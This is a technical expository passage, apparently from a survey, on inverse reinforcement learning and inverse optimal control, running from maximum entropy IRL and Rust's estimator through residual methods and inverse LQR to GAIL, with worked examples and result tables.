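Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matched the expert's feature expectations, but many policies and mixtures of policies can do that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose between them in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using a principle that Jaynes set out in 1957. Among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, or uncertainty, because that distribution adds no preference beyond what the constraints require.

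For deterministic dynamics, let P(ζ) be the probability of a route ζ, f(ζ) its feature totals and f_E the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to two constraints: the average features must equal f_E, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Give the constraints multipliers θ and λ, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

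where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes. The multipliers θ turn out to be reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

To find θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the expert's routes, which is θ·f_E − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the features under the model, so the gradient is

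f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. The learner raises the weight of any feature that it collects too little of, and stops when the totals match.

In the cleaning example, the expert spends 60 per cent of its time in the kitchen. The maximum entropy reward is higher for the kitchen by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 per step, and the learner picks the kitchen with probability 0.6 at every step. The projection method ends with a reward of zero, which is consistent with a perfectly optimal expert. If the expert makes mistakes, the same behaviour suggests a mild preference for the kitchen.

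Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn how taxi drivers choose routes. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and matched them to a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

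One rival method was an action-based model, in which the probability of a turn is proportional to the exponential of the best total reward obtainable after it. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or a road that later forks, and all three routes are equally good. The action-based model gives the direct road a probability of one half and each branch of the fork one quarter, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route one third.

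| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Routes matched over at least 90 per cent of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning road costs at all, since the action-based model achieved much of it too. The maximum entropy model had a clearer advantage in the probability it assigned to the drivers' actual routes, which was nearly three times the action-based model's, as a geometric average. The experiment tested only predictions, because the drivers' true costs were unknown.

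### Separating choice from luck

Unlike a driver's turn onto a road, many actions have uncertain results. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions, an approximation they offered for problems where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The formula can be very inaccurate elsewhere. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. The formula gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of 0.1e⁴ + 0.9 = 6.36, so it predicts that the expert gambles 70 per cent of the time. This happens because the formula exponentiates the reward of the lucky outcome as if the expert could choose that outcome, when the expert can choose only whether to gamble.

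Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by measuring only the uncertainty in the actions, each given what the expert knew when choosing it:

Σₜ E[ −log π(uₜ | states up to time t, earlier actions) ].

Maximising this causal entropy with the dynamics fixed, while still matching the expert's features, gives the same three equations for Q, V and π as Rust's model, apart from the discount. Because Q now averages over the possible next states before the exponential is applied, the gamble has weight e^0.4 = 1.49 and its predicted frequency falls to 35 per cent. The gradient is still the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's.

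The 2010 paper calls this task inverse optimal control and cites Kalman. It tests the method on a simulated helicopter, using five flights by a hovering controller with added noise. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The cost function from the causal entropy method produced a controller that did better than the demonstrations. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, a soft-optimal policy is the usual linear feedback plus random scatter. Its expected cost matches that of the demonstrations, and removing the scatter can only reduce that cost.

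### The economists' estimator and the roboticists'

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proved that Rust's estimator and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods produce the same soft-optimal policy for given weights, and both choose the weights that make the expert's actions most probable. For both, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. For other forms of reward, the derivatives of the reward with respect to its parameters replace the features.

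The two accounts agree on the forked road. In Rust's model, a driver who takes the road with the fork can later pick the better of two options, each with its own shock. This makes that road worth log 2 more than the direct one. The driver takes it with probability two thirds, so each route again has a probability of one third.

In Rust's model, however, an odd choice is a good response to something the analyst did not observe, whereas the maximum entropy derivation gives no reason for the expert's variation. An analyst cannot determine the cause from choice records, but it affects how a designer should use the estimated reward. If the variation is due to mistakes, a robot should omit it, as the helicopter controller did. If it reflects useful information, a robot without that information may do worse than the expert even with the right reward.

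Sanghvi and colleagues place Hotz and Miller's method in the same family. It fits the same kind of likelihood but evaluates the future using an estimate of the expert's policy instead of the soft-optimal policy. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed in 2002 how to repeat the method, using each fitted policy to evaluate the future in the next round. This usually takes fewer than ten rounds, and it converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate is close enough.

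The form of the noise also affects how much the learner can infer. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) considers an expert who takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an action at random. Such an expert makes serious mistakes as often as trivial ones, so the error rate does not show how much better the best action is. With shocks to the payoffs, serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. In tests on small grids, O'Briant's adaptation of Abbeel and Ng's projection method to payoff shocks was slightly less accurate than Rust's algorithm but up to 27 times faster.

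### Fitting the value function first

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoided repeated planning in another way. In their version of the control problem, the controller directly chooses the probabilities π(x′ | x) of the next state. Without control, the plant would follow its passive dynamics p(x′ | x). The controller pays a state cost q(x) plus a price for changing those probabilities, equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If v(x) is the least total cost still to come, the optimal controller is

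π(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)) / Σ p(y | x) exp(−v(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible next states y.

The learner fits v to the observed transitions by maximum likelihood, without solving a forward problem. For tasks that end on reaching a target, it then calculates the cost from

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(y | x) exp(−v(y)).

Inverse-optimal design follows the same order, except that here the learner obtains the value function from data instead of choosing it. The answer is unique because the penalty on control is fixed in advance.

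Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that the 2008 maximum entropy method solves a special case of this inverse problem, in which the passive dynamics make all reachable next states equally likely. On grid worlds, the two methods gave the same result, and fitting v was about 20 times faster. The expert in these tests was solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so the learned policy was only approximately optimal. Its cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on a grid of size 40.

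The drawback of fitting a value function v is that it depends on the dynamics as well as on the expert's costs. Sanghvi and colleagues note that a learner that fits v may generalise poorly when the function's parameters do not carry over to a new environment.

### What noise adds to the scalar example

Suppose the expert on the plant dx/dt = x + u still uses a gain of 3 on average, but its actions scatter around −3x with a variance of 0.1. We can model this with an entropy-regularised cost, the long-run average of

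qx² + ru² − τH,

where H is the entropy of the expert's action distribution in the current state. The temperature τ is the value the expert places on randomness. With p from the Riccati equation as before, the optimal policy is

π(u | x) ∝ exp(−(ru² + 2pxu)/τ).

This is a normal distribution with mean −(p/r)x and variance τ/(2r). The mean is the same feedback law as before, so a gain of 3 still gives q/r = 3. If τ = 1, a variance of 0.1 gives r = 5, so q = 15.

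The scale of the cost, which could not be recovered from the noiseless expert, comes here from the assumed temperature. If τ = 2, the same records give r = 10 and q = 30 instead. Rust's scale likewise came from the assumed variance of the shocks until the engine price was used to set it. The assumption does no harm when the learner only needs to predict this expert. For the plant with a = 4, both sets of estimates predict a gain of about 8.36 and a variance of 0.1.

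### When any reward is allowed

All the learners so far were restricted to a limited set of rewards. Rust mostly used simple functions of mileage, Ziebart and colleagues used 22 road features, and the scalar learner used a quadratic cost with no product of state and action. Without such a limit, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

To see this, take any such policy π and let the reward be

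R(x, u) = log π(u | x).

If V = 0 in every state, the first soft-optimality equation gives Q(x, u) = log π(u | x). The second then gives V(x) = log Σᵤ π(u | x) = log 1 = 0, which agrees with the assumption. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp(log π) = π, for any dynamics and any discount factor.

A learner that can choose any reward can therefore produce any such policy. Finding the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable is then the same as finding the policy that makes them most probable, which is behavioural cloning with log loss.

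In the scalar example, the log-policy reward is −5(u + 3x)² plus a constant. With its sign reversed, this quadratic term is five times the cost that Kreindler and Jameson used to show that every linear feedback law is optimal. If the plant changes to a = 4, the best controller for this reward is still u = −3x, the clone's unstable controller.

The quadratic reward recovered earlier differs from it by one term:

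−15x² − 5u² = −5(u + 3x)² + 30x(x + u).

On the original plant, 30x(x + u) is the rate of change of 15x². Adding the change in a function of the state to a reward is potential shaping, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. On the new plant, the rate of change of 15x² is 30x(4x + u), so the extra term is no longer potential shaping, and the two rewards lead to different controllers.

Rust's results include a practical case of the same problem. With a linear cost curve, a model in which Zurcher planned ahead fitted the data better than one in which he ignored the future. When Rust allowed the cost to be any function of mileage, both models fitted the newer buses' records equally well, with a log-likelihood of −110.832. A lecture note from Caltech gives the general calculation for two options. Once the analyst sets the reward of one option to zero in every state, the choice and transition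 probabilities determine the reward of the other, so some reward fits whatever choices were made.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, put the log-policy reward to practical use. Their method first trains a clone π̂ and then defines the reward

α( log π̂(u | x) − log p(u | x) ),

where p is a default policy, such as choosing uniformly at random, and α is a temperature. Finally, it improves the clone by reinforcement learning with this reward, using either new experience or additional recorded data. The last step uses a temperature below α, because at α itself the clone would already be optimal.

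The intended reward is positive for the expert's actions in familiar states and negative for other actions there. In unfamiliar states the clone should fall back on the default policy, which makes the reward zero. This gives a learner that has drifted away from the demonstrations an incentive to return, which an ordinary clone lacks. Standard neural networks often produce extreme outputs far from the data, so Watson and colleagues had to design networks that return to the default there.

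These methods improve on cloning by using further information about the environment and by assuming that familiar states are good places to be. They are not meant to recover the expert's true reward. To predict behaviour under new conditions, a learner has to restrict the reward itself, and this restriction separates maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning from cloning. The taxi model had 22 features for a network with 900,000 possible moves. It gave a mile of a given type of road the same reward everywhere, so trips in one part of Pittsburgh helped predict routes in another. With a separate reward for every move, it could have fitted the drivers' choices at the junctions they passed, but it would have learned nothing about the rest of the city.

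## From 2010: control theory fits objectives to recorded movement

Kalman's test starts from a known control law, and the 1965 study of human operators borrowed fitted laws from earlier experiments. A recording of someone walking across a room contains only a trajectory. To estimate an objective from it, control researchers chose a list of possible costs in advance and asked how much weight each should have. They assumed that the expert solves

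minimise over u: ∫ c·φ(x, u) dt, subject to dx/dt = f(x, u).

The researcher knows the features φ and the dynamics f and must find the weights c. The cost is a weighted sum of features, like the reward that Abbeel and Ng used. With nonlinear dynamics there is usually no formula for the optimal control law, so the researcher cannot find the weights by working backward through the Riccati equation.

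### Solving the forward problem for every trial cost

In 2010, Mombaur, Truong and Laumond used motion-capture recordings to model the paths people take when they walk to a goal, then put the model on a humanoid robot. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, describe the method as bilevel because it has one search inside another. The inner level takes a trial set of weights and solves the forward problem to predict a trajectory. The outer level measures the squared difference between the predicted and recorded trajectories and picks new weights to reduce it.

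For example, suppose an expert controls the scalar plant dx/dt = x + u with gain 3, and is recorded starting from x = 1. With r fixed at 1, a trial weight of q = 1 gives a gain of 2.41 and a squared error of 0.086, summed over states and actions. Raising q to 8 gives a gain of 4 and an error of 0.133. The error is zero at q = 3.

The method evaluates a cost function by the movement it produces, which is what someone programming a robot cares about. It is slow because every trial requires solving the forward problem completely. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm for bus engines was slow for the same reason.

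### Checking the optimality conditions instead

Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed a faster approach in 2011, and Johnson and colleagues adapted it to continuous time. Instead of predicting a trajectory, they ask how nearly the recorded one satisfies the conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy. These conditions come from Pontryagin's minimum principle and involve a costate p(t), the rate at which the remaining cost would rise if something pushed the state slightly:

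dp/dt = −∂/∂x [c·φ + p·f]
0 = ∂/∂u [c·φ + p·f].

The derivatives of φ and f are evaluated along the recording, so they are known. The only unknowns are c and p, and both equations are linear in them.

For the scalar expert, x = e^(−2t) and u = −3e^(−2t). With r = 1, the second condition is 2u + p = 0, so p = 6e^(−2t). The first condition is dp/dt = −2qx − p, which becomes −12 = −2q − 6 after dividing by e^(−2t). This gives q = 3 without testing any trial cost functions.

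Real recordings rarely satisfy the conditions exactly for any weights. Johnson and colleagues therefore choose c and p to minimise the residual, the squared violation of the two conditions summed over the run. This minimisation is a linear-quadratic problem, so solving it takes one Riccati equation and one least-squares step. Setting every weight to zero would make the residual zero, so they fix one weight in advance, for example at 1.

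They compared the two approaches on three simulated systems, alongside continuous-time versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning. The first system was a random linear plant with a quadratic cost. The second was a unicycle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The third was a thin elastic wire held by two robot grippers, whose shape locally minimises its elastic energy. For the wire, distance along its length replaces time, and the weights are its stiffnesses. In each trial, every method received one perfect recording, the true dynamics and the right features. The table gives the computing time and the error in the weights, averaged over 50 trials.

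| Method | Linear plant | Unicycle | Elastic wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel | 280 s, 0.070 | 448 s, 0.033 | 95 s, 0.034 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 68 s, 0.17 | 63 s, 0.51 | 9 s, 0.89 |
| Maximum margin planning | 117 s, 0.70 | 280 s, 0.52 | 15 s, 0.97 |
| Residual | 4 s, 0.00000006 | 2 s, 0.00003 | 1 s, 0.00004 |

On the linear plant, the bilevel method solved 129 forward problems per trial and the residual method solved none. Abbeel and Ng's method had large weight errors, but these matter less because the method is designed only to match the expert's feature totals. Its squared trajectory error on the linear plant was 0.0001.

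These conditions were ideal for the residual method, because the true weights make the residual exactly zero when there is no noise and the model is correct. Johnson and colleagues also added an unknown term to the expert's cost that none of the methods could represent. The residual method was still the most accurate when this term was small, but did about as well as the others when it was large. They left noisy and incomplete measurements to later work.

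### When a small residual misleads

Fixing one weight does not always rule out a meaningless answer. Suppose the features for the scalar plant include x² + xu, which is half the rate of change of x² and so is only potential shaping. A cost made of this feature alone gives zero residual for every recording, even if the expert behaved badly. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) point out in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* that a constant cost has the same defect.

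A faulty recording can also have a residual of zero. If a sensor records the scalar expert's action as −2.8x instead of −3x, the two conditions give q = 2.8 and hold exactly. The recording is impossible, because the state falls at a rate of 2x and the recorded action would make it fall at only 1.8x. The residual doesn't detect this because it doesn't include the dynamics. A bilevel fit would reveal the problem, since none of its predicted runs could match both the states and the actions.

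Even with perfect data, the conditions guarantee only that small changes to the trajectory would not improve it. For example, a driver can take every corner perfectly on a route that is much too long, and a planner given the cost recovered from that drive might choose a completely different route. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that there is no guarantee of how well a controller based on the recovered cost will perform.

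### A likelihood that looks only near the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treated local optimality as an advantage, because people may find it easier to demonstrate taking corners well than following a perfect route. They began with the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward r(u). Calculating this probability exactly requires comparing the demonstration with every other possible sequence, which is impractical when states and actions are continuous and high-dimensional.

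Levine and Koltun replaced r(u) near the demonstration with a quadratic approximation. The comparison then becomes an integral with a known answer, and the log-probability is roughly

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π.

Here g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d is the number of action values. The first term penalises a nonzero gradient, much as a residual method does. The second term favours rewards for which the demonstration lies on a sharp peak, so it excludes the zero reward.

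A single action shows the difference. Let the reward be −w(u − 2)², and suppose the expert chooses u = 2.1. The gradient is −0.2w, so a residual method would return w = 0 unless the analyst fixed the scale. The log-probability is −0.01w + ½ log(2w) plus a constant, which is greatest at w = 50. As in the noisy scalar example, the size of the expert's deviation sets the scale of the reward.

In one test, simulated experts moved across a plane with a reward peak at the centre and four pits around it. Some of their example paths were optimal overall and others only locally. Given either kind, Levine and Koltun's method learned a reward that led to the correct policy. The earlier maximum entropy method did not converge to the correct policy from locally optimal examples, however many it received. It also had to divide the plane into a grid, which added errors. On a simulated robot arm, the grid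 became too large to use with more than two links, while Levine and Koltun's method handled longer arms with little loss of accuracy.

They also recorded people driving a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. For an aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 for the person in held-out recordings. For a tailgating style, the averages were 97.5 and 115.3. The person's true reward was unknown, so these figures measure only how closely the learned driving resembled the person's.

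The method needs features that change smoothly and, in its 2012 form, deterministic dynamics and a fixed time limit. It also does not use the routes an expert rejected, which are evidence about the expert's reward if the expert really did choose the best route.

### Linear plants with unknown dynamics

All three methods need a model of the plant. Since about 2021, control researchers have developed methods for linear plants that use data instead of a model, usually under the name "inverse reinforcement learning". These methods still address the inverse LQR problem, with a quadratic cost. Many start with an initial cost, then repeatedly evaluate or improve a policy under it and adjust the cost according to the difference from the expert. Some also need an initial stabilising controller.

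Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, replace the loop with a convex problem, which standard software can solve without getting stuck in a local minimum. For a discrete-time plant x′ = Ax + Bu and an expert with u = −Kx, the basic procedure is:

1. Regress the expert's actions on its states to estimate K. Regress its next states on its states to estimate F = A − BK, which describes the plant under the expert's control.
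2. Choose any positive definite effort cost R.
3. Find a state cost Q with no negative values, and a positive definite P, that come as close as possible to satisfying

   P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF
   (R + BᵀPB)K = BᵀPA.

4. Solve the forward LQR problem for Q and R to get a stabilising controller.

The matrix P gives the cost still to come, xᵀPx. The first equation sets this cost equal to the cost of the current step plus the cost still to come from the next state. The second means that no other action would be better. Both equations are linear in P and Q once K and F are known, so minimising the squared errors is a convex problem.

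Suppose an expert on the plant x′ = 2x + u takes the actions −1.6 and −0.64 and passes through the states 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The regressions give K = 1.6 and F = 0.4. With R = 1, the second equation is 1.6(1 + p) = 2p, so p = 4. The first equation then gives q = 4 − 2.56 − 0.64 = 0.8.

The third step uses A and B. If the learner doesn't know them, the expert's records give only one equation, a − 1.6b = 0.4, so the learner has to try other actions itself. If it applies u = 0.5 at x = 1 and reaches 2.5, then a + 0.5b = 2.5, and the two equations give a = 2 and b = 1. Nguyen and Dao's data-driven versions use the learner's experiments either to estimate A and B in this way or to fit products such as BᵀPA directly.

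They tested the method on a simulated power system with three state variables (valve position, mechanical power and frequency) and one input. To see how a poor first step affects the result, they gave the method estimates of K with known errors. The table shows the error in the gain each version returned.

| Error in the estimated gain | Both equations exact | Both equations approximate | Data-driven version | Earlier iterative algorithm |
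|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.000017 | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | No solution | 3.02 | 1.57 | 3.62 |

The first two versions recover the expert's gain when the estimate is exact, and otherwise make the error somewhat larger. Requiring exact equations fails in the last row, where the error exceeds the size of the expert's gain.

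The data-driven column is hard to accept because a method given a gain with an error of 0.5, and no other information about the expert's gain, should not return one that is almost exactly right. Nguyen and Dao do not explain this. Their printed constraint for this version also forces the state cost to be zero or negative, which would exclude the correct answer p = 4 in the scalar example. The program that produced the figures may have differed from the printed one.

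Nguyen and Dao then gave the learner a different plant and required it to reproduce the expert's closed loop, so that its state would move exactly as the expert's did. This goal differs from optimising the expert's cost on the new plant. In the continuous-time scalar example, the expert's deviation decays as e^(−2t). When a rises to 4, the learner needs a gain of 6 to copy that decay, whereas minimising the recovered cost gives a gain of about 8.36. A gain of 6 would require q/r = 36 − 48 = −12, so no positive weights make it optimal.

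To get round this, they let the cost include products of state and action. The learner then matched its target gain to within 0.0000016, while the earlier algorithm, which has no such products, was off by 10.8. The close match is little evidence about the expert, because the learner fitted the cost to a controller it had already chosen, and Kreindler and Jameson had shown in 1972 that costs of this kind can make any linear control law optimal.

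### The right gain from the wrong weights

An algorithm can reproduce an expert's controller using a cost very different from the expert's. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, studied systems that suffer sudden shocks as well as continuous noise. Their algorithm is given the expert's gain but not the system's dynamics. It starts with a small state cost. At each step, it finds an improved policy under the current cost, then increases the cost by an amount that depends on the gap between the policy's gain and the expert's. They prove that every policy along the way stabilises the system.

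In their simulation, the expert's cost was x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². The learner was told the weight on effort and had to find the rest. Its two algorithms gave these results:

| | Weight on x₁² | Weight on x₁x₂ | Weight on x₂² | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.228, 0.774 |
| From the expert's data | 5.98 | −1.07 | 0.065 | 2.218, 0.784 |
| From the learner's own data | 4.38 | −2.13 | 0.44 | 2.228, 0.781 |

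The expert's cost weighted the second variable three times as heavily as the first. The first algorithm's cost weights the first variable about 90 times as heavily as the second, yet both gains are within about 1.5 per cent of the expert's. Du and colleagues count this as success because they set out to find any cost with the same optimal gain. But a biologist who read the algorithm's weights as the expert's preferences would rank the two variables in the wrong order.

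If the dynamics are also unknown, the estimates of both the dynamics and the cost can be wrong. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, estimate both from a single recorded run. They prove that their algorithm's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/k after k rounds, but the algorithm aims to find any combination of dynamics and cost that reproduces the run. The scalar expert's run fits a plant with a = 1, b = 1 and a cost ratio of q/r = 3 as well as it fits one with a = −0.5, b = 0.5 and q/r = 15. The first plant is unstable without control and the second is stable, so the two models imply different responses to a controller failure.

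*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows how a deadline can remove this ambiguity. An expert with a fixed end time usually changes its gain as the end approaches, because there is less time left to benefit from an action. Suppose the scalar expert's gain falls from 3 to 1. When the gain is 3, the deviation x shrinks at a rate of 2x, and when it is 1, the deviation holds steady for a moment. The learner therefore has two equations, a − 3b = −2 and a − b = 0, which give a = 1 and b = 1. With several inputs, the gain has to vary in enough different ways for the learner to separate their effects.

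Yu and Ni prove that the true cost can then also be recovered, up to scale, under two further conditions. The final cost must be a known multiple of the running state cost, and no other permitted weights may satisfy the optimality conditions. To measure how close the second condition is to failing, they use an index equal to the smallest change in the residual that a fixed-size change in the weights can cause. If the index is close to zero, very different weights have almost the same residual, and a little noise can determine which weights are recovered.

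The problem can be severely ill-conditioned even for the scalar plant with known dynamics. With a = 10 and q/r = 1, the optimal gain is about 20.05. An expert who put almost no weight on deviations would still use a gain of about 20, so in this range the gain depends only slightly on the cost. Overestimating the gain by 1 per cent raises the estimate of q/r from 1 to about 5.1, and underestimating it by 1 per cent lowers the estimate to about −3.

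### Does more data lead to the right answer?

An estimator is statistically consistent if it approaches the correct answer as the amount of data grows. Yu and Ni prove this for their method with noisy measurements of a linear plant. Wang and colleagues prove a form of it for nonlinear plants with random disturbances. Their learner looks for weights c and a value function V, the expected discounted cost still to come, that satisfy

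c·φ(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] − V(x) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The left-hand side is the extra cost of taking action u once and behaving optimally afterwards. It should be zero for the expert's own actions, so the learner minimizes its total over the recorded pairs. Because the inequality covers every state and action, it rules out costs under which the expert is only locally optimal. Wang and colleagues approximate the unknown functions with polynomials, which makes the search a convex problem. Convexity matters for consistency because the usual proofs apply only to the global minimum, and a search that stops at a local minimum may never approach the right answer.

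As the degree of the polynomials and the number of demonstrations grow, the expert's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if no other weights fit the expert's behaviour. For instance, always choosing u = 0 is optimal under both a cost of u² and a cost of u⁴. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, that the expert is exactly optimal, and that the demonstrations start from all over the state space.

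### What control theorists assume and machine-learning researchers do not

The guarantees in control theory come from restricting the problem. In Nguyen and Dao's power system, the unknown state cost is defined by only six numbers, and the linear dynamics allow a direct check of whether a controller is stable. This check is valuable in a power station because an unstable controller can do damage before anyone evaluates its average cost. However, the check is reliable only if the model is accurate, and a quadratic cost cannot represent a preference such as overtaking on one side.

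Machine-learning researchers usually accept weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger problems and more varied rewards. Ziebart and colleagues, whose taxi model covered a city's road network, tested it in practice by whether it predicted new routes. Levine and Koltun combined parts of both traditions. They used derivatives of the dynamics, as a control engineer would, and in one version let the reward be a flexible nonlinear function of its features. That version could learn the robot-arm task from the position of the arm's tip alone, which the versions with linear rewards could not, but they did not prove that the resulting controller would be stable.

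## From 2016: imitation as matching the expert's distribution of states and actions

Most of the inverse methods described so far estimate an objective, then solve a forward problem to find the policy that optimises it. Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps together select a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. A learner that needs only the policy can therefore search for such a policy directly, without producing a cost function.

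### Why the two steps amount to matching

Ho and Ermon began with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning but dropped the list of features, so that the cost could be any function of state and action. With that much freedom a learner can overfit a few demonstrations, so they added a convex penalty ψ(c), called a regulariser, which makes some costs less attractive than others. The inverse step is then

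maximise over costs c: −ψ(c) + min over policies π of { E_π[c] − H(π) } − E_expert[c],

where H is causal entropy. The minimum inside is the forward problem. The outer search looks for a cost under which the expert does well and other policies do badly.

The proof replaces policies with occupancy measures ρ because expected cost is linear in ρ. A measure is attainable if it is nonnegative and the visits to each state equal that state's starting probability plus the discounted arrivals there. These conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two attainable measures is also attainable. The entropy is strictly concave in ρ, which makes the expression convex in ρ. The expression is also concave in the cost c, so the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter.

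Putting the minimum first leaves a maximisation over c alone:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) }.

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. The policy that reinforcement learning finds from the recovered cost is the one that solves

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

The regulariser ψ thus sets how the learner measures closeness to the expert. If ψ is constant, ψ* is zero for a perfect match and infinite otherwise, so the learner must match the expert's distribution exactly. The costs are then the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match, and in this sense inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of a matching problem.

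In the earlier cleaning robot example, the expert spends 60 per cent of its time in the kitchen. Let p be the learner's share of time there and d the kitchen's cost minus the study's. With no regulariser, the expression is (p − 0.6)d − H(p). If p is anything but 0.6, an extreme enough d makes the expression arbitrarily large, so its maximum over d is smallest at p = 0.6. A soft-optimal learner chooses that share when d = −0.41, which is the maximum entropy reward with its sign reversed.

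Now suppose the regulariser limits the difference between the two costs to 0.2. The penalty for a mismatch is then at most 0.2 × |p − 0.6|. The entropy term pulls p towards 0.5, so the learner stops at p = 0.55. With any limit above 0.41, the learner matches the expert exactly.

### From apprenticeship learning to GAIL

A regulariser like the one that capped the difference at 0.2 is an indicator function, which is zero for permitted costs and infinite for all others. Its conjugate is the largest value of E_π[c] − E_expert[c] over the permitted costs, which is the objective of apprenticeship learning. Ho and Ermon showed that the older algorithms differ only in which costs they permit. If the permitted costs are weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the objective is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations. If the weights must instead be nonnegative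 and add up to 1, it is Syed and Schapire's criterion, the largest amount by which the learner's expectation of any single feature exceeds the expert's.

These classes are small enough to work with, but the guarantee covers only the costs they contain. A constant regulariser doesn't restrict the costs, but it requires the learner to match the expert's distribution exactly. In a large environment, the demonstrations miss almost every state-action pair, and under exact matching the learner could never visit the missing pairs.

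Ho and Ermon designed a regulariser between these extremes. It allows any negative cost function but penalises those that put the expert's own pairs close to zero, the top of the range. Its conjugate is the best score that a classifier D can achieve:

max over D of { E_π[log D(x, u)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(x, u))] }.

D(x, u) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Apart from a constant, this score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is zero only when they are identical. Generative adversarial networks use the same score to produce realistic images: one network generates images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon therefore called their method generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It repeats these steps:

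1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that it better separates these records from the expert's.
3. Treat log D as a cost and take one reinforcement learning step to reduce its total. The step limits how far the policy can move, because the gradient estimates are noisy.

The method needs no model of the dynamics and no further help from the expert. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert for each task on its true cost, then recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives scores on the five walking and running tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations, where higher is better. The feature-matching method is a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's, and the game method is a neural-network version of Syed and Schapire's.

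| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game method | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL's advantage was smaller on easier tasks. On three classic problems, such as balancing a pole, feature matching scored slightly higher than GAIL in four of the twelve settings, although Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did best. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, cloning scored −11 with four demonstrations. GAIL scored −67 with the same number, worse than a random policy's −43, and an entropy bonus improved its score only to −32. With eleven demonstrations, GAIL and cloning scored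 about the same.

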